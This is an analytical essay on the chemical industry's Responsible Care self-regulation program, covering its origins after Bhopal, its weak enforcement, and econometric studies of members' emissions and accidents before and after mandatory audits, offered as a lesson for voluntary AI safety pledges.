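# The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program and What It Shows About Voluntary AI Safety Pledges

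## What Responsible Care asked of chemical companies after Bhopal

Responsible Care is the chemical industry's code of environmental, health and safety conduct. Canadian chemical producers launched it in 1985, and the main US trade association, called the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) until 2000 and now the American Chemistry Council (ACC), adopted it at the end of the decade. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had some version of it (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004, *Responsible Care*). The US association requires every member company to take part, but no law obliges a company to be a member, and through the 1990s the association did very little to companies that fell short. Writers on AI governance have taken an interest in the program because AI companies have also made public promises about safety that no law obliges them to make or keep.

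### An industry with one reputation

On 3 December 1984, highly toxic methyl isocyanate leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killing between 3,000 and 10,000 people and injuring many thousands more (Barnett and King, 2008, *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*). The industry had already received bad publicity for incidents including the dioxin release at Seveso, Italy, in 1976 and the buried chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State. After Bhopal, Monsanto's director for environmental communication complained that even minor spills now reached the front page, and insurers grew wary of anything involving chemicals, including operations that posed no risk to the public. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, while the unfavourable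 share rose from 40% to 58%.

Executives could see that blame spread beyond the company responsible. In the early 1980s, Dow Canada measured how opinion of the company varied with distance from its plants. People within six kilometres had views about Dow itself, but those farther away judged it by their opinion of the chemical industry, so good conduct at Dow's plants made almost no difference to them.

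The chemical industry had a particular reason to adopt a code. Its companies sell mostly to other manufacturers, as Nash points out in *Industry Codes of Practice*, so the public hears about their accidents but rarely notices their products. Drug companies have also had disasters, but patients feel the benefit of a medicine directly, and the pharmaceutical industry had no plans for a similar code.

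The Canadian association wrote a nonbinding one-page statement of good intentions in 1979. A dozen members signed it in 1983. Others held back, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might use the statement as the standard of proper care after an accident. Bhopal and a dismal opinion poll led the association to make commitment to the statement a condition of membership in 1984. Its task forces then drafted six detailed codes, which a panel of outside experts and environmental and labour advocates sent back for revision, typically six or seven times. According to Moffet and colleagues, the Canadian companies wanted to prevent a Bhopal at home and also hoped to forestall tighter regulation.

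Sources differ by a year on when the United States followed. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1990-1991 Directory* records that the board approved the program in September 1988 and that members voted on 30 October 1988 to require participation. King and Lenox put the start in October 1989 and count 1990 as the first year of participation.

### Ten principles and a hundred practices

The US program had ten guiding principles. Members pledged to respond to community concerns, to make chemicals that people could handle and dispose of safely, and to give health, safety and the environment priority in planning. They also pledged to report hazards promptly, advise customers, run their plants safely, support research and help clean up hazardous substances from past disposal. Finally, they agreed to work with government on laws and standards, and to share what they learned with others in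 the trade.

The program had six codes under its principles, with more than 100 management practices in total. The codes covered community awareness and emergency response, pollution prevention, process safety, distribution, employee health and safety, and product stewardship, which means looking after a chemical once it has left the factory. Some of the practices were concrete. For example, the Chemical Manufacturers' Association's *Responsible Care* codes required an emergency exercise at least once a year and a safety review of every new or modified facility before start-up.

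Almost all of them prescribed activities without specifying results. The pollution prevention code is the clearest example, because pollution is easy to measure. It had 14 practices. A company had to commit its senior management to reductions, inventory the wastes and releases at each facility, assess the harm these might do, discuss the findings with employees and neighbours, set priorities and goals, and update the inventory every year. The sixth practice required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", preferably at the source, then by recycling and last by treatment. The code set no amount or deadline for the reduction. It referred to a substantial long-term downward trend and accepted that releases might rise in some years as production grew. Each company chose its own targets. King and Lenox note that a company could have met the requirement by redesigning a production process,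 phasing out a solvent or using less paper in its offices.

The code set no single emission limit, which is defensible because chemical plants differ enormously, and one limit would have been too strict for some and trivial for others. But this left outsiders with no clear standard for telling whether a company had broken the code.

### Enforcement in the 1990s

The bylaws required members to make "good-faith efforts". Once a year, each company graded its own progress on every practice and sent the association a form signed by its chief executive. According to a CMA publication, companies "move at the pace that's right for them". Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, a study of the program in Australia and to a lesser extent the United States, compared such arrangements to letting companies mark their own exams. The forms recorded how far a company had got in adopting the practices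 but did not measure whether its plants had become cleaner or safer.

At first, only a consultant hired by the association to add up the results knew how any single company was doing. In 1994 the association began offering optional reviews by teams of industry managers and outsiders, including at least one person from the community. The team visited the company and checked that it had, for example, a written plan for transport accidents, but did not judge whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who could read it. By July 2000, about half the members had gone through a review.

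Pressure on companies grew over the decade. In 1996 the board gave them until the end of 1999 to adopt every practice. It also began passing the names of lagging companies to one of its committees, whose members and staff urged those companies to do more. Nash reports that some firms resigned at that point. The program did not require outside audits until 2005.

The association's stated policy was to revoke the membership of any company that persistently operated in a way inconsistent with the program, but it never did so in those years. In 1998 a board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

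Antitrust law is part of the explanation. Competitors that jointly fine or boycott one of their own risk legal trouble, as Lenox (2003) explains in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, and a member that dislikes a penalty can leave. A trade association also depends on its members' dues. But antitrust law can't fully explain it, because a neighbouring association did expel companies. The National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members store and deliver chemicals, terminated three memberships in 1995 and nine more after 1998, all for refusing outside review. The distributors had a commercial reason to accept this. Their suppliers, the big chemical manufacturers, were already auditing them because Responsible Care required manufacturers to check on distributors. So the program had much more force over companies that depended on its members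 for business than over the members themselves.

### Free riding or peer pressure

Well before anyone had data, economists and sociologists had disagreed about whether a program like this can work. Both start from the shared reputation that Dow Canada had noticed. Lenox describes that reputation as a commons, like a fishery, that all the firms draw on and any of them can spoil. If some firms spend money to improve it, the rest benefit whether or not they contribute, so each firm is tempted to free ride.

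A firm can free ride from outside the association or from within it. Economists distinguish two problems with free riding from within. The first is adverse selection. If nobody screens applicants, the companies with the worst records will join for cover because they have the most to hide. The second is moral hazard. Once a company enjoys the good name of membership, it has less reason to keep spending on pollution control if nobody can see what it spends. King and Lenox add that a common code can make matters worse by acting as a smoke screen, because companies that all sign the same document look alike. Without a common code, they would answer public criticism in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences.

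Some scholars argue, however, that formal penalties matter less than this account implies. Chief executives dislike lagging behind their peers, and the CMA, which held thousands of meetings and forums a year, regarded embarrassment as its strongest means of pressure. Managers may also come to see answering neighbours' questions as an ordinary part of running a plant. Since cutting waste sometimes saves money, members might improve just by learning one another's methods. A few very large firms could also bear much of the cost. The industry's reputation matters so much to a company like DuPont that paying to improve it may be worthwhile even if others contribute little.

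Gunningham thought the free-rider account might be too cynical about motives. Firms may be willing to do their fair share and hold back only because they cannot be sure that others are doing theirs, which is known as the assurance problem. If so, reliable information about what other firms are doing could achieve a lot, even with few penalties. But self-graded forms do not supply that information, and he expected the program as it stood to fail whichever account of motives was right. He noted that the association of smaller Australian speciality manufacturers had already withdrawn from Responsible Care, citing its cost and the risk of having to disclose commercial secrets.

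Interviews at 16 mid-sized US firms in 1995, which Nash summarises, give some support to each camp. Responsible Care had changed little beyond the paperwork at some companies, while people at others called it a whole new way of thinking and senior managers had put serious resources into it. Nearly all the firms had more contact with their neighbours and made tougher demands on their distributors. Inside the plant, the program mostly reinforced what the company was already inclined to do.

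### What members stood to gain

Membership offered some insurance. After an accident a company could point to the code as evidence that it had followed accepted practice and had not been negligent. (This is the Canadian lawyers' worry turned around. They had feared that a company which signed and fell short would be handing the court a standard to judge it by.)

Members may also have faced less scrutiny from inspectors. *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?* (2018), a study by researchers at Purdue University and the State University of New York, compared how the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, treated participants and non-participants. It focused on planned inspections because all other types are triggered by something at the facility, so a safer plant would have fewer of them anyway. Participants had fewer planned inspections,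 and possibly more lenient ones, but were no less likely to be inspected overall. The researchers still considered the difference a substantial relief because planned inspections are more stringent than other types.

The benefit that the founders had cared about most was protection from other companies' accidents, and Barnett and King found a way to measure it with share prices. They collected 92 accidents at US chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, each of which had injured or killed someone, and left out Bhopal as too extreme. They then looked at the shares of the other firms among 735 with chemical operations. For each firm $i$ they estimated, from the 254 days before an accident, how its return $R_{it}$ usually moved with the return on the whole market, $R_{mt}$. The abnormal return is whatever that relationship fails to predict:

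$$AR_{it} = R_{it} - (a_i + B_i R_{mt})$$

The damage to a firm that had nothing to do with the accident is the sum of its abnormal stock returns through the fifth day afterward.

Before Bhopal, an accident at one company lowered the share price of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3% on average. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the average drop was about 1.1%, roughly what the companies responsible for the accidents lost on average over the whole period. After the program began, the loss to other firms was negligible.

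Before the program, an accident at a member of the association hurt other chemical firms more than an accident at a non-member did, by about 0.8 percentage points after adjusting for company size. After the program began, that extra damage disappeared. But members were no better protected than non-members when another firm had an accident. Each member was limiting the harm its own accidents did to the whole industry, so a firm could benefit without joining. Economists expect free riding in that situation, yet the program held together, and Barnett and King admit that they cannot say why.

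The before-and-after comparison is less solid than the percentages suggest. Only about 4% of the observations come from before Bhopal. Memories of the disaster might also have faded on their own in the 1990s, although a variable for the time since Bhopal did not explain the results. The study also did not measure communication, its proposed explanation for the difference. Members gave thousands of plant tours, the association spent millions on advertising, and companies helped one another respond quickly to problems. All of this could reassure investors and neighbours whether or not the plants were improving, and King and Lenox had already found no sign that members were cutting their pollution faster than other firms.

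## Did members cut pollution and accidents faster than non-members?

King and Lenox could compare members with other firms because the US government has required industrial plants to report their toxic releases to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), since 1987. The TRI relies on figures from the plants themselves and covers manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees that make or process more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or use more than 10,000 pounds in some other way.

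King and Lenox studied emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of those firms were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they tended to be large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox studied emissions because accidents are too rare to show much about how well a particular firm manages its plants.

### Measuring a plant against others like it

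Pounds released would have been a poor measure on their own. The TRI lists phosgene, which armies have used as a weapon, alongside food colouring. King and Lenox therefore weighted each of the 246 chemicals that stayed on the list throughout the period, using the quantities above which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires a company to report a spill. The weight is one divided by that quantity. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. The toxicity-weighted emissions of plant $i$ in year $t$ are

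$$E_{it} = \sum_c w_c\, e_{cit}$$

where $e_{cit}$ is the number of pounds of chemical $c$ released and $w_c$ is its weight.

Big plants release more than small ones, and a plant making artificial fibres releases more than one bottling industrial gases, however well its managers do their jobs. So for each sector $j$ in each year, King and Lenox estimated how emissions rose with the size of the plant, $s_{it}$, and subtracted the prediction from the actual figure:

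$$RE_{it} = E_{it} - (\alpha_{jt} + \beta_{1jt}s_{it} + \beta_{2jt}s_{it}^2)$$

A plant with a positive standardised score polluted more than expected for its size and line of business. A firm's score is the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants counting for more, and its relative improvement is the fall in that score from one year to the next.

The weak point is the measure of plant size. The TRI does not record how much a plant produces, so King and Lenox started with employee numbers from 1996 and estimated size in earlier years, mostly from the yearly changes in production that the plants had reported.

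The firms that belonged in 1990 were larger than non-members, concentrated more on chemicals and had better-known names, which King and Lenox measured by asking business students which companies or brands they recognised. Members also operated in dirtier sectors and polluted more than was normal for those sectors. This could mean that firms with bad records joined for cover, or that the program attracted the firms with the most to learn. King and Lenox found little evidence that dirty firms rushed to join later or that clean ones left. They also warn that members may have looked dirtier than they were, either because they reported their emissions more carefully or because they needed fewer workers for the same output.

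### Slower, or just not faster

King and Lenox first pooled all the yearly observations from 1990 to 1996 and found that members improved more slowly than non-members, after adjusting for size, visibility, focus on chemicals and how much the firm and its sectors polluted. The estimate for membership was -0.045, significant at the 1% level. That is roughly a ninth of a standard deviation a year, since the standard deviation of firms' yearly relative improvement was about 0.4.

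Members may differ from other firms in unmeasured ways, which can bias a pooled comparison. A fixed-effects model removes the differences that last throughout the period by comparing each firm with itself at other times. The estimate in this model was -0.070, which is larger than the pooled estimate but not statistically significant (standard error 0.040, 95% range about -0.15 to +0.01). The range is wide because the estimate depends on the small number of firms that joined or left the program between 1990 and 1996. Firms that belonged throughout have no years outside the program for comparison.

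King and Lenox marked the hypothesis that members improved faster "not supported" and the hypothesis that members improved more slowly "weakly supported". They urged caution about claiming that the program had slowed members' improvement, and were more confident that it had not sped it up. Other summaries have often been blunter. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a student newspaper report on Lenox's research, describes members' improvement as "significantly slower" than the industry's. That matches the pooled estimate but leaves out the fixed-effects one, and many readers will have taken "significantly" to mean "much".

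There is better evidence for a gap in a second test, which gets less attention. Here King and Lenox used each firm's yearly percentage fall in toxicity-weighted emissions and included the years from 1987 to 1989, before the program began. They counted firms that already belonged to the association as members in those years too, and then asked how much each group's pace had changed from 1990 onward. In the pooled firm-level model, non-members' yearly improvement rose by 0.108, or about 11 percentage points. For members, the model subtracts 0.091 from that:

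$$0.108 - 0.091 = 0.017$$

So members were improving hardly any faster than before, while the rest of the industry had sped up considerably. This gap remains significant with fixed effects, since every long-standing member now has years both before and after the program began. The same sum for each of the four versions that King and Lenox ran gives these changes in yearly improvement:

| Version | Non-members | Members | Gap |
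|---|---|---|---|
| Firms, pooled | +0.108 | +0.017 | 0.091 |
| Firms, fixed effects | +0.119 | +0.011 | 0.108 |
| Plants, pooled | +0.131 | +0.057 | 0.074 |
| Plants, fixed effects | +0.193 | +0.107 | 0.086 |

Members sped up in the plant-level versions of the analysis, though by less than non-members. The claim that members did not speed up is therefore true only of the firm-level results.

The reason for the gap is less clear. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have improved non-members' performance more than members', perhaps by drawing the attention of campaigners and neighbours to firms outside it. If so, Responsible Care reduced pollution, but comparing members with non-members would not show it. Alternatively, members may have already made the cheap cuts in pollution.

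The models also explain very little of the variation between firms, about 7% in the first pooled test and 2.5% in the second. King and Lenox attribute some of this to the way emissions fall. A plant's releases drop sharply when it installs a scrubber or a new process, then change little for years. The average difference between members and non-members can still be real, but membership would have been almost useless for predicting a firm's emissions the next year. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions also fell by nearly half over the period, so members were improving more slowly within an industry that was getting much cleaner.

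### Correcting for who joined

In the working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger argue that neither of King and Lenox's main models can settle the question. The pooled model does not correct for self-selection, which could bias its results in either direction. The program will look worse than it is if firms join because they find pollution hard to cut and want help, but better if they join when they already planned to clean up. The fixed-effects model depends on the few plants that changed membership status. Both models also use the production changes that plants report to the TRI, which Gamper-Rabindran and Finger consider nearly worthless. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80 on the form. Such errors tend to push estimates toward zero.

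They used instrumental variables to address this. An instrument is something that makes a firm more or less likely to join but has no other connection with pollution at the plant being studied. The analysis then uses only the differences in membership that the instrument explains. For example, if local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less because it has already done some of the work. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member's plant, but the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to change anything in Louisiana. If firms in Dow's position join more often and their other plants then pollute differently, membership is the likely reason.

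For firms with several plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used characteristics of the other plants as instruments, such as the kind of neighbourhood they were in and how much of their pollution fell under strict federal rules. This works only if a cleaner process at one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another, which is a strong assumption because these companies are supposed to be good at sharing methods. For firms with a single plant, the instruments included whether the firm had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed and how common participation was in its part of the industry. These are harder to defend, because firms that joined a trade association in the 1980s may differ from others in lasting ways that also affect pollution. The instruments passed the standard statistical tests. Such tests can expose a bad instrument, but as Gamper-Rabindran and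 Finger acknowledge in the working paper, passing them does not prove that an instrument is good.

The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with statistically equivalent plants owned by non-members, and raised its pollution intensity, which adjusts for the size of the operation, by 15.1%. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year, so by this estimate membership offset nearly four years of reductions.

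That finding is much harsher than King and Lenox's, and it also differs from the working paper's. In the working paper, which covered 2,735 plants and mainly measured air pollution per employee, the estimated increase was 5% for all plants and 3% for those belonging to firms with several plants. Neither was statistically significant, and the 95% range for the effect ran from a 2% decrease to a 12% increase. Some versions of the model gave increases of 7% to 9%, but these were significant only at the looser 10% level. Because the same two researchers got estimates from roughly zero to 16% out of similar data, the 15.9% should not be quoted as a settled figure. The conclusion that there was no average reduction is much better supported, since even the favourable end of the working paper's range is a cut of only 2%.

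In the working paper, membership was associated with pollution intensity about 0.24 higher on the model's logarithmic scale before correcting for self-selection, and 0.05 higher afterward. Most of the apparent harm therefore came from the kind of firm that joined. King and Lenox's pooled estimate probably makes the program look worse than it was for the same reason.

Some economists predict that a core of firms will make real cuts in pollution to keep a program credible, even while others free ride. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore also looked for plants that the program might have helped. They found significant reductions at only about 1% of members' plants. The estimated effect was more favourable at dirtier plants, possibly because they had the most to gain from other members' methods.

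Members' air pollution intensity fell faster than non-members' in the raw data, but that advantage disappears when the regressions compare plants with similar histories, sizes and products. According to a footnote in the working paper, intensity fell by 11.8% a year for members between 1990 and 2000, against 2.6% for non-members. Members also started out far dirtier, and a few extremely dirty plants dominate these averages (the standard deviation across plants is ten times the mean), so large cuts at a handful of members' plants could account for most of the 11.8%.

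### The accident study

Pollution prevention was only one of the six codes, and managers who remembered Bhopal may have cared more about leaks and explosions. After BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the national commission on the disaster recommended that the drilling industry adopt self-regulation modelled on Responsible Care. This made it pressing to know whether the program prevented accidents, which nobody had yet tested.

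*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) tested whether Responsible Care membership reduced accidents, using data on 2,963 plants belonging to 1,867 firms between 1988 and 2001. It counted accidents that employers had to report to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), meaning those that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran concluded that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants per year, a fall of 69%. For accidents involving things like leaks, fires and explosions, or violations of rules that overlap with the program's codes, the fall was 5.75 per 100 plants, or 86%.

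These effects are very large for a program in which members graded themselves, and there are good reasons to doubt their size. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides, reports that members' plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 per 100 plants per year against 1.12. The benefit appears only after adjusting for the kind of plants members own. Both effects are significant only at the 10% level, and there is no significant effect on fatal accidents.

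The estimates are also inconsistent. The estimated reduction of 2.99 implies that members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants per year without the program, nearly four times the rate at non-members' plants. The implied rate for the narrower group of leaks, fires and rule violations is 6.70, but it cannot be higher than the rate for the wider group, which includes all of the same accidents. The two figures come from separate models with wide margins of error. The program may still have prevented accidents, but the percentages deserve little weight.

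Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also tried a simpler method, matching members' plants with non-members' plants that had similar recorded characteristics. This gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants per year, which would be about 30% fewer than members' plants would otherwise have had. Matching cannot correct for unrecorded differences, but 0.66 is still the more believable estimate. At $26 million in property damage per accident, a reduction of that size would prevent about $180 million in damage a year across the members' plants.

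### Whether the instrument holds up

The larger estimates depend on a single instrument, the share of a firm's TRI emissions that the law classes as hazardous air pollutants. Federal rules require plants to control those pollutants with the best available technology. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran reason that a firm with a high share has to make expensive cuts anyway, so it may as well join Responsible Care for the good publicity. In their data, firms with a higher share did join more often.

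The researchers must also assume that the share has no direct effect on accidents, and they make a fair case for this. Burning off or absorbing fumes before they leave the plant is a different job from fitting guards on machinery or watching for a dangerous build-up of pressure, and different agencies regulate the two. Less exposure to toxic fumes might eventually save lives, but chronic illness takes years to develop and would not appear in a count of sudden deaths and hospital admissions. However, the mix of chemicals a firm handles may affect both what it emits and what can go wrong. The researchers controlled for how polluting each plant was, which accounts for some of this but perhaps not all.

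The first half of the argument has less support. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, expected the instrument to make firms less likely to join, because a firm already paying for compulsory controls might not want the extra cost of a voluntary program. In their data from 1995 to 2010, it had no significant effect on joining. Their 2017 appendix to *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents* applies Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's model to separate periods. For 1995 to 2004, firms with a higher share of hazardous pollutants were less likely to be members, the reverse of the original result. Membership had no significant effect on accidents in that period, and the estimate was in the direction of more accidents. For 2005 to 2010, membership was associated with fewer accidents, significant at the 10% level,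 but the instrument had almost no relationship with joining, so it could do little to correct for self-selection.

The samples and control variables differ, so this is not an exact replication. Li and colleagues accept that the program may have reduced accidents at first. They suggest that the benefit was limited to the early years and early members, or that the rest of the industry later caught up.

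### Why accidents might fall when emissions do not

The same program could plausibly have succeeded on safety and failed on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that a company with fewer accidents can expect lower insurance and liability costs, but many of the chemicals in the TRI were unregulated, so releasing less of them might earn the company nothing. The costs also differ. Safety depends largely on senior managers paying attention and correcting mistakes, and workers have an obvious interest in cooperating, while cutting routine emissions often means rebuilding a process or buying equipment to treat the waste.

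Responsible Care's signed annual forms and peer pressure were much better suited to getting executives' attention than to making them spend money. Plants also had to audit their own safety, and the program's safety practices were more concrete than its open-ended pollution code.

The same reasoning may explain why Li and colleagues found no difference in later years. If good safety practice is cheap and pays for itself, non-members have good reason to adopt it too, and once they do, membership no longer makes a plant safer. A modest difference in either direction would also have been very hard to detect, because OSHA recorded only 150 accidents in 16 years at the 1,460 plants in their sample, 55 of them at members' plants.

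## What changed when outside auditors became mandatory

King and Lenox ended their 2000 paper with a hypothesis about what Responsible Care lacked. They suggested that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions administered by "informed outsiders." Outsiders can judge a firm without bias and have no competitor to damage, but they need information on each firm's performance, which King and Lenox thought would be very difficult to get in industries without a public record like the TRI. Their candidates included a government regulator (like the one behind the nuclear industry's program), journalists or campaigners who publish what companies do, and independent certifiers, which the chemical association chose.

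### Why the association changed the program

King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, an article for Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, that his research with Lenox had "a direct role" in helping the program achieve its promise. He cited a federal report but did not name it. By his account, the industry resisted at first, then changed the program's leadership, brought in third-party verification and designed a way to discipline and help firms that fell short. Terry Yosie, the program's vice president, gave King's account some support in 2002, when he told the Duke Chronicle that the program was taking Lenox's research seriously, along with other criticism.

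The program drew plenty of other criticism. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, called 192 members' plants with nine questions about policies that the program required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered all nine. According to Li and colleagues, when the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

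Customers were also pressing for outside checks. In September 1999, Ford and General Motors announced that their main suppliers would need certification under ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management systems. According to Nash, the association tried to persuade the carmakers that Responsible Care was at least as good, but Ford doubted the program's review procedures and insisted on an independent auditor.

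Meanwhile, the share of the program's original activities covered by government rules had risen from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002, according to a trade article cited in a December draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Companies that had adopted every practice had nothing further to adopt, and some members had begun to distance themselves from the program. King and Lenox's paper probably helped prompt the association to act, but the association had several other reasons too.

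The change took most of a decade. It started with optional peer reviews, which began in 1994 according to Nash and in 1996 according to later accounts. In June 2000 the association's board decided to rank the 191 members on some aspects of their performance and circulate the ranking among them. It approved mandatory certification in June 2002 and adopted a new management system to replace the old codes. Certification became compulsory in 2005. Members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits and have had to repeat them every three years since. A company that refuses an audit can lose its membership.

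It is unclear whether the association would carry out that threat. Li and colleagues wrote in 2014 that it had still never expelled a member for failing to comply, and there is no documented case since. Forced departures might be hard to see from outside, since a company under pressure can resign before it is expelled.

The association's Public Advisory Panel lost its role while outside auditors were gaining one. A former panel member recalls in *Environmental Ethics* that the association abolished the panel in 2000 and its short-lived successor in 2006.

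### What the auditors check

The auditors check a company's management system, meaning the policies, procedures and records it uses to set goals, pursue them, measure progress and correct mistakes. A company can have its system certified under Responsible Care alone or under a combined standard that also satisfies ISO 14001, but neither option sets a limit on emissions.

*Sector Specific Scheme Requirements* (2018), which sets out the terms of the audit firm SAI Global, illustrates what the audits involve. Auditors read the company's documents, check that staff follow the procedures, and tell the company about any inconsistency between its targets and its results. They therefore judge results only against targets that the company has set for itself.

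Auditors visit the headquarters and a sample of plants. A company meets its obligation for the three-year cycle by completing the minimum sample set by the association, but the unvisited plants get no recognition of their own. DNV's *RC14001 & RCMS* confirms that the Responsible Care option requires no further visit until the next cycle. SAI Global gives companies that skip the yearly visits a document that covers their system only as of its date of issue.

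Each company chooses its auditor from an approved list and pays for the audit. One auditor, SAI Global, assigns each client an account manager, plans the audit jointly with the client, and offers a preliminary visit to find major problems before the certification audit. The client receives the report and can fix what the auditors found before the certificate is issued. The public learns much less, though SAI Global keeps an online directory of the companies it has certified, and the association's website has also shown which members hold certificates.

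The auditors are independent of the association, but the companies they judge pay them. They know a lot about procedures and can withhold a certificate, but only the association can remove a member. This arrangement falls some way short of what King and Lenox had proposed.

### Emissions before and after 2005

A simple comparison of members' emissions before and after 2005 would not isolate the effect of the audits, because emissions were falling across the whole industry. Economists deal with this by subtracting the change at plants that faced no new requirement, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that members' plants release an average of 200 tonnes a year before the audits and 150 tonnes afterward, while non-members' plants go from 100 tonnes to 75. The estimated effect is

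$$(150 - 200) - (75 - 100) = -25$$

or a cut of 25 tonnes. This assumes that without audits members' plants would have cut the same number of tonnes as the others. But both groups in the example cut their emissions by exactly a quarter. If members would otherwise have matched the others' percentage cut, the audits achieved nothing.

The choice matters here because members' plants released more than other plants, and it largely explains why the findings changed between drafts. In a May 2013 draft covering 4,169 plants, Vidovic and colleagues reported that certification had reduced toxic air releases by about 49,000 pounds per plant per year, a result significant at the 1% level. In percentage terms, the reduction was only about 1% and far from statistically significant.

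By December they had cut the sample to 935 plants, dropping single-plant firms and any plant that had passed between a member and a non-member. Their percentage model had this form:

$$\ln(E_{it}+1) = a_i + g_t + \delta C_{it} + \beta x_{i,t-1} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $E_{it}$ is the pounds of toxic chemicals that plant $i$ released to the air in year $t$. The term $a_i$ accounts for whatever stays constant about the plant, $g_t$ for whatever affected all plants that year, and $x$ for other influences such as government inspections. $C_{it}$ is 1 for members' plants from 2005 onward and 0 otherwise, so $\delta$ is the effect of certification. The estimate of $\delta$ was 0.048, a rise of about 5%, with a standard error of 0.092. The estimated fall in pounds had shrunk to about 28,000 and was significant only at the 10% level. Vidovic and colleagues now concluded that they had no robust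 evidence of a reduction.

The published study, by Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It also found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions, and this held across a variety of models, including some that corrected for self-selection. Li and colleagues had already cited the May 2013 finding in 2014 as a reason to keep certification, even though they had found no effect on accidents.

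The finding of "no discernible effect" is imprecise, since the 95% range around the December estimate runs from a fall of about 12% to a rise of about 26%. In the same draft, members' plants were about 10% below the level the model would otherwise predict in 2009 and 12% below it in 2010, and the shift since 2005 was statistically significant in both years. This suggests that the audits may have taken time to work. However, those years fell during and just after a deep recession, which may have affected members' larger plants differently, and two good years at the end of a study are weak evidence of a lasting trend.

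### Accidents before and after 2005

The accident study had the same basic design. In the version published in 2018, Li and colleagues used 10,315 yearly observations of 1,136 plants owned by 566 firms, also from 1996 to 2010. They found no significant effect of certification on the probability or severity of accidents, whether or not they corrected for self-selection.

The raw counts in their 2014 draft, which had a larger sample, show little sign of a change. Members' plants averaged 3.2 reportable accidents a year in the ten years before 2005 (32 in total) and 3.8 a year from 2005 to 2010 (23 in total). Non-members' plants went from 5.9 a year to 6.0. Members' plants had no accidents in 2009, but they had also had none in 2004, before the audits began.

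There were so few accidents that the study could have missed even a large effect. The draft's main estimate was that certification raised a plant's yearly chance of an accident by 0.09 percentage points, with a 95% range from a fall of 0.44 points to a rise of 0.62. The average chance at a member's plant was about 0.8%, so the data are consistent with certification halving the accident rate or raising it by three quarters.

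### Why the audits may have made little difference

The most obvious explanation is that the audits examined management practices. A plant can keep excellent records, assign responsibilities clearly and review its goals every year, and still release as much solvent as before. If a company sets itself modest targets, an auditor can confirm that it met them even if its emissions haven't fallen.

Auditors who depend on their clients for repeat business may also be reluctant to fail them. But this can't be the whole explanation. Companies also hire their own auditors under ISO 14001, the standard on which the association modelled its certification, yet the two studies that Vidovic and colleagues regard as the most systematic found that plants with ISO 14001 certificates cut their pollution more than plants without them. The results may differ because those companies volunteered for an audit,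 perhaps because they already meant to improve, whereas Responsible Care imposed audits on every member.

King was more optimistic about the reform. He wrote that newer research seemed to suggest a positive effect, citing a 2005 article in which he, Lenox and Ann Terlaak reported that participants had become more likely to have management systems that were reducing toxic waste. But that article appeared in the year certification became compulsory, before members had completed a round of audits, so it provides little evidence about what the audits achieved.

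The spread of government regulation explains accidents better than it explains emissions. Workplace safety rules apply to both members and non-members, so an auditor who confirms that a plant follows them may add little. But many of the chemicals in the TRI had no legal limit, so audits had more room to reduce those emissions.

The studies may also have obscured a real effect. They counted all members' plants as certified from 2005, although companies had until the end of 2007 to finish their first audits and auditors visited only some of the plants. Members had known since June 2002 that audits were coming and could have started preparing, which would make the years before 2005 look better. The accident study also excluded companies that left the association between 2001 and 2005. If the prospect of an audit drove out the worst performers, as a good screening system should, the results would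 not include that benefit.

The evidence so far suggests that a large average cut in emissions is unlikely, but a modest one is possible. There is too little data on accidents to draw even a tentative conclusion like this.

### The association's own figures

The American Chemistry Council makes a more favourable case. Members must report their performance each year and undergo outside audits, according to its *Measuring Our Progress to Enhance Our Performance*. Since 2024 they have also had to report more about their air emissions, water use and climate commitments. Chemical Processing reported that Canada's association agreed in early 2026 to make the US certification model the only route for its members.

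According to *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), auditors cover nearly 1,200 member facilities, and members have made these changes since 2017:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Sulphur oxide emissions intensity | -39% |
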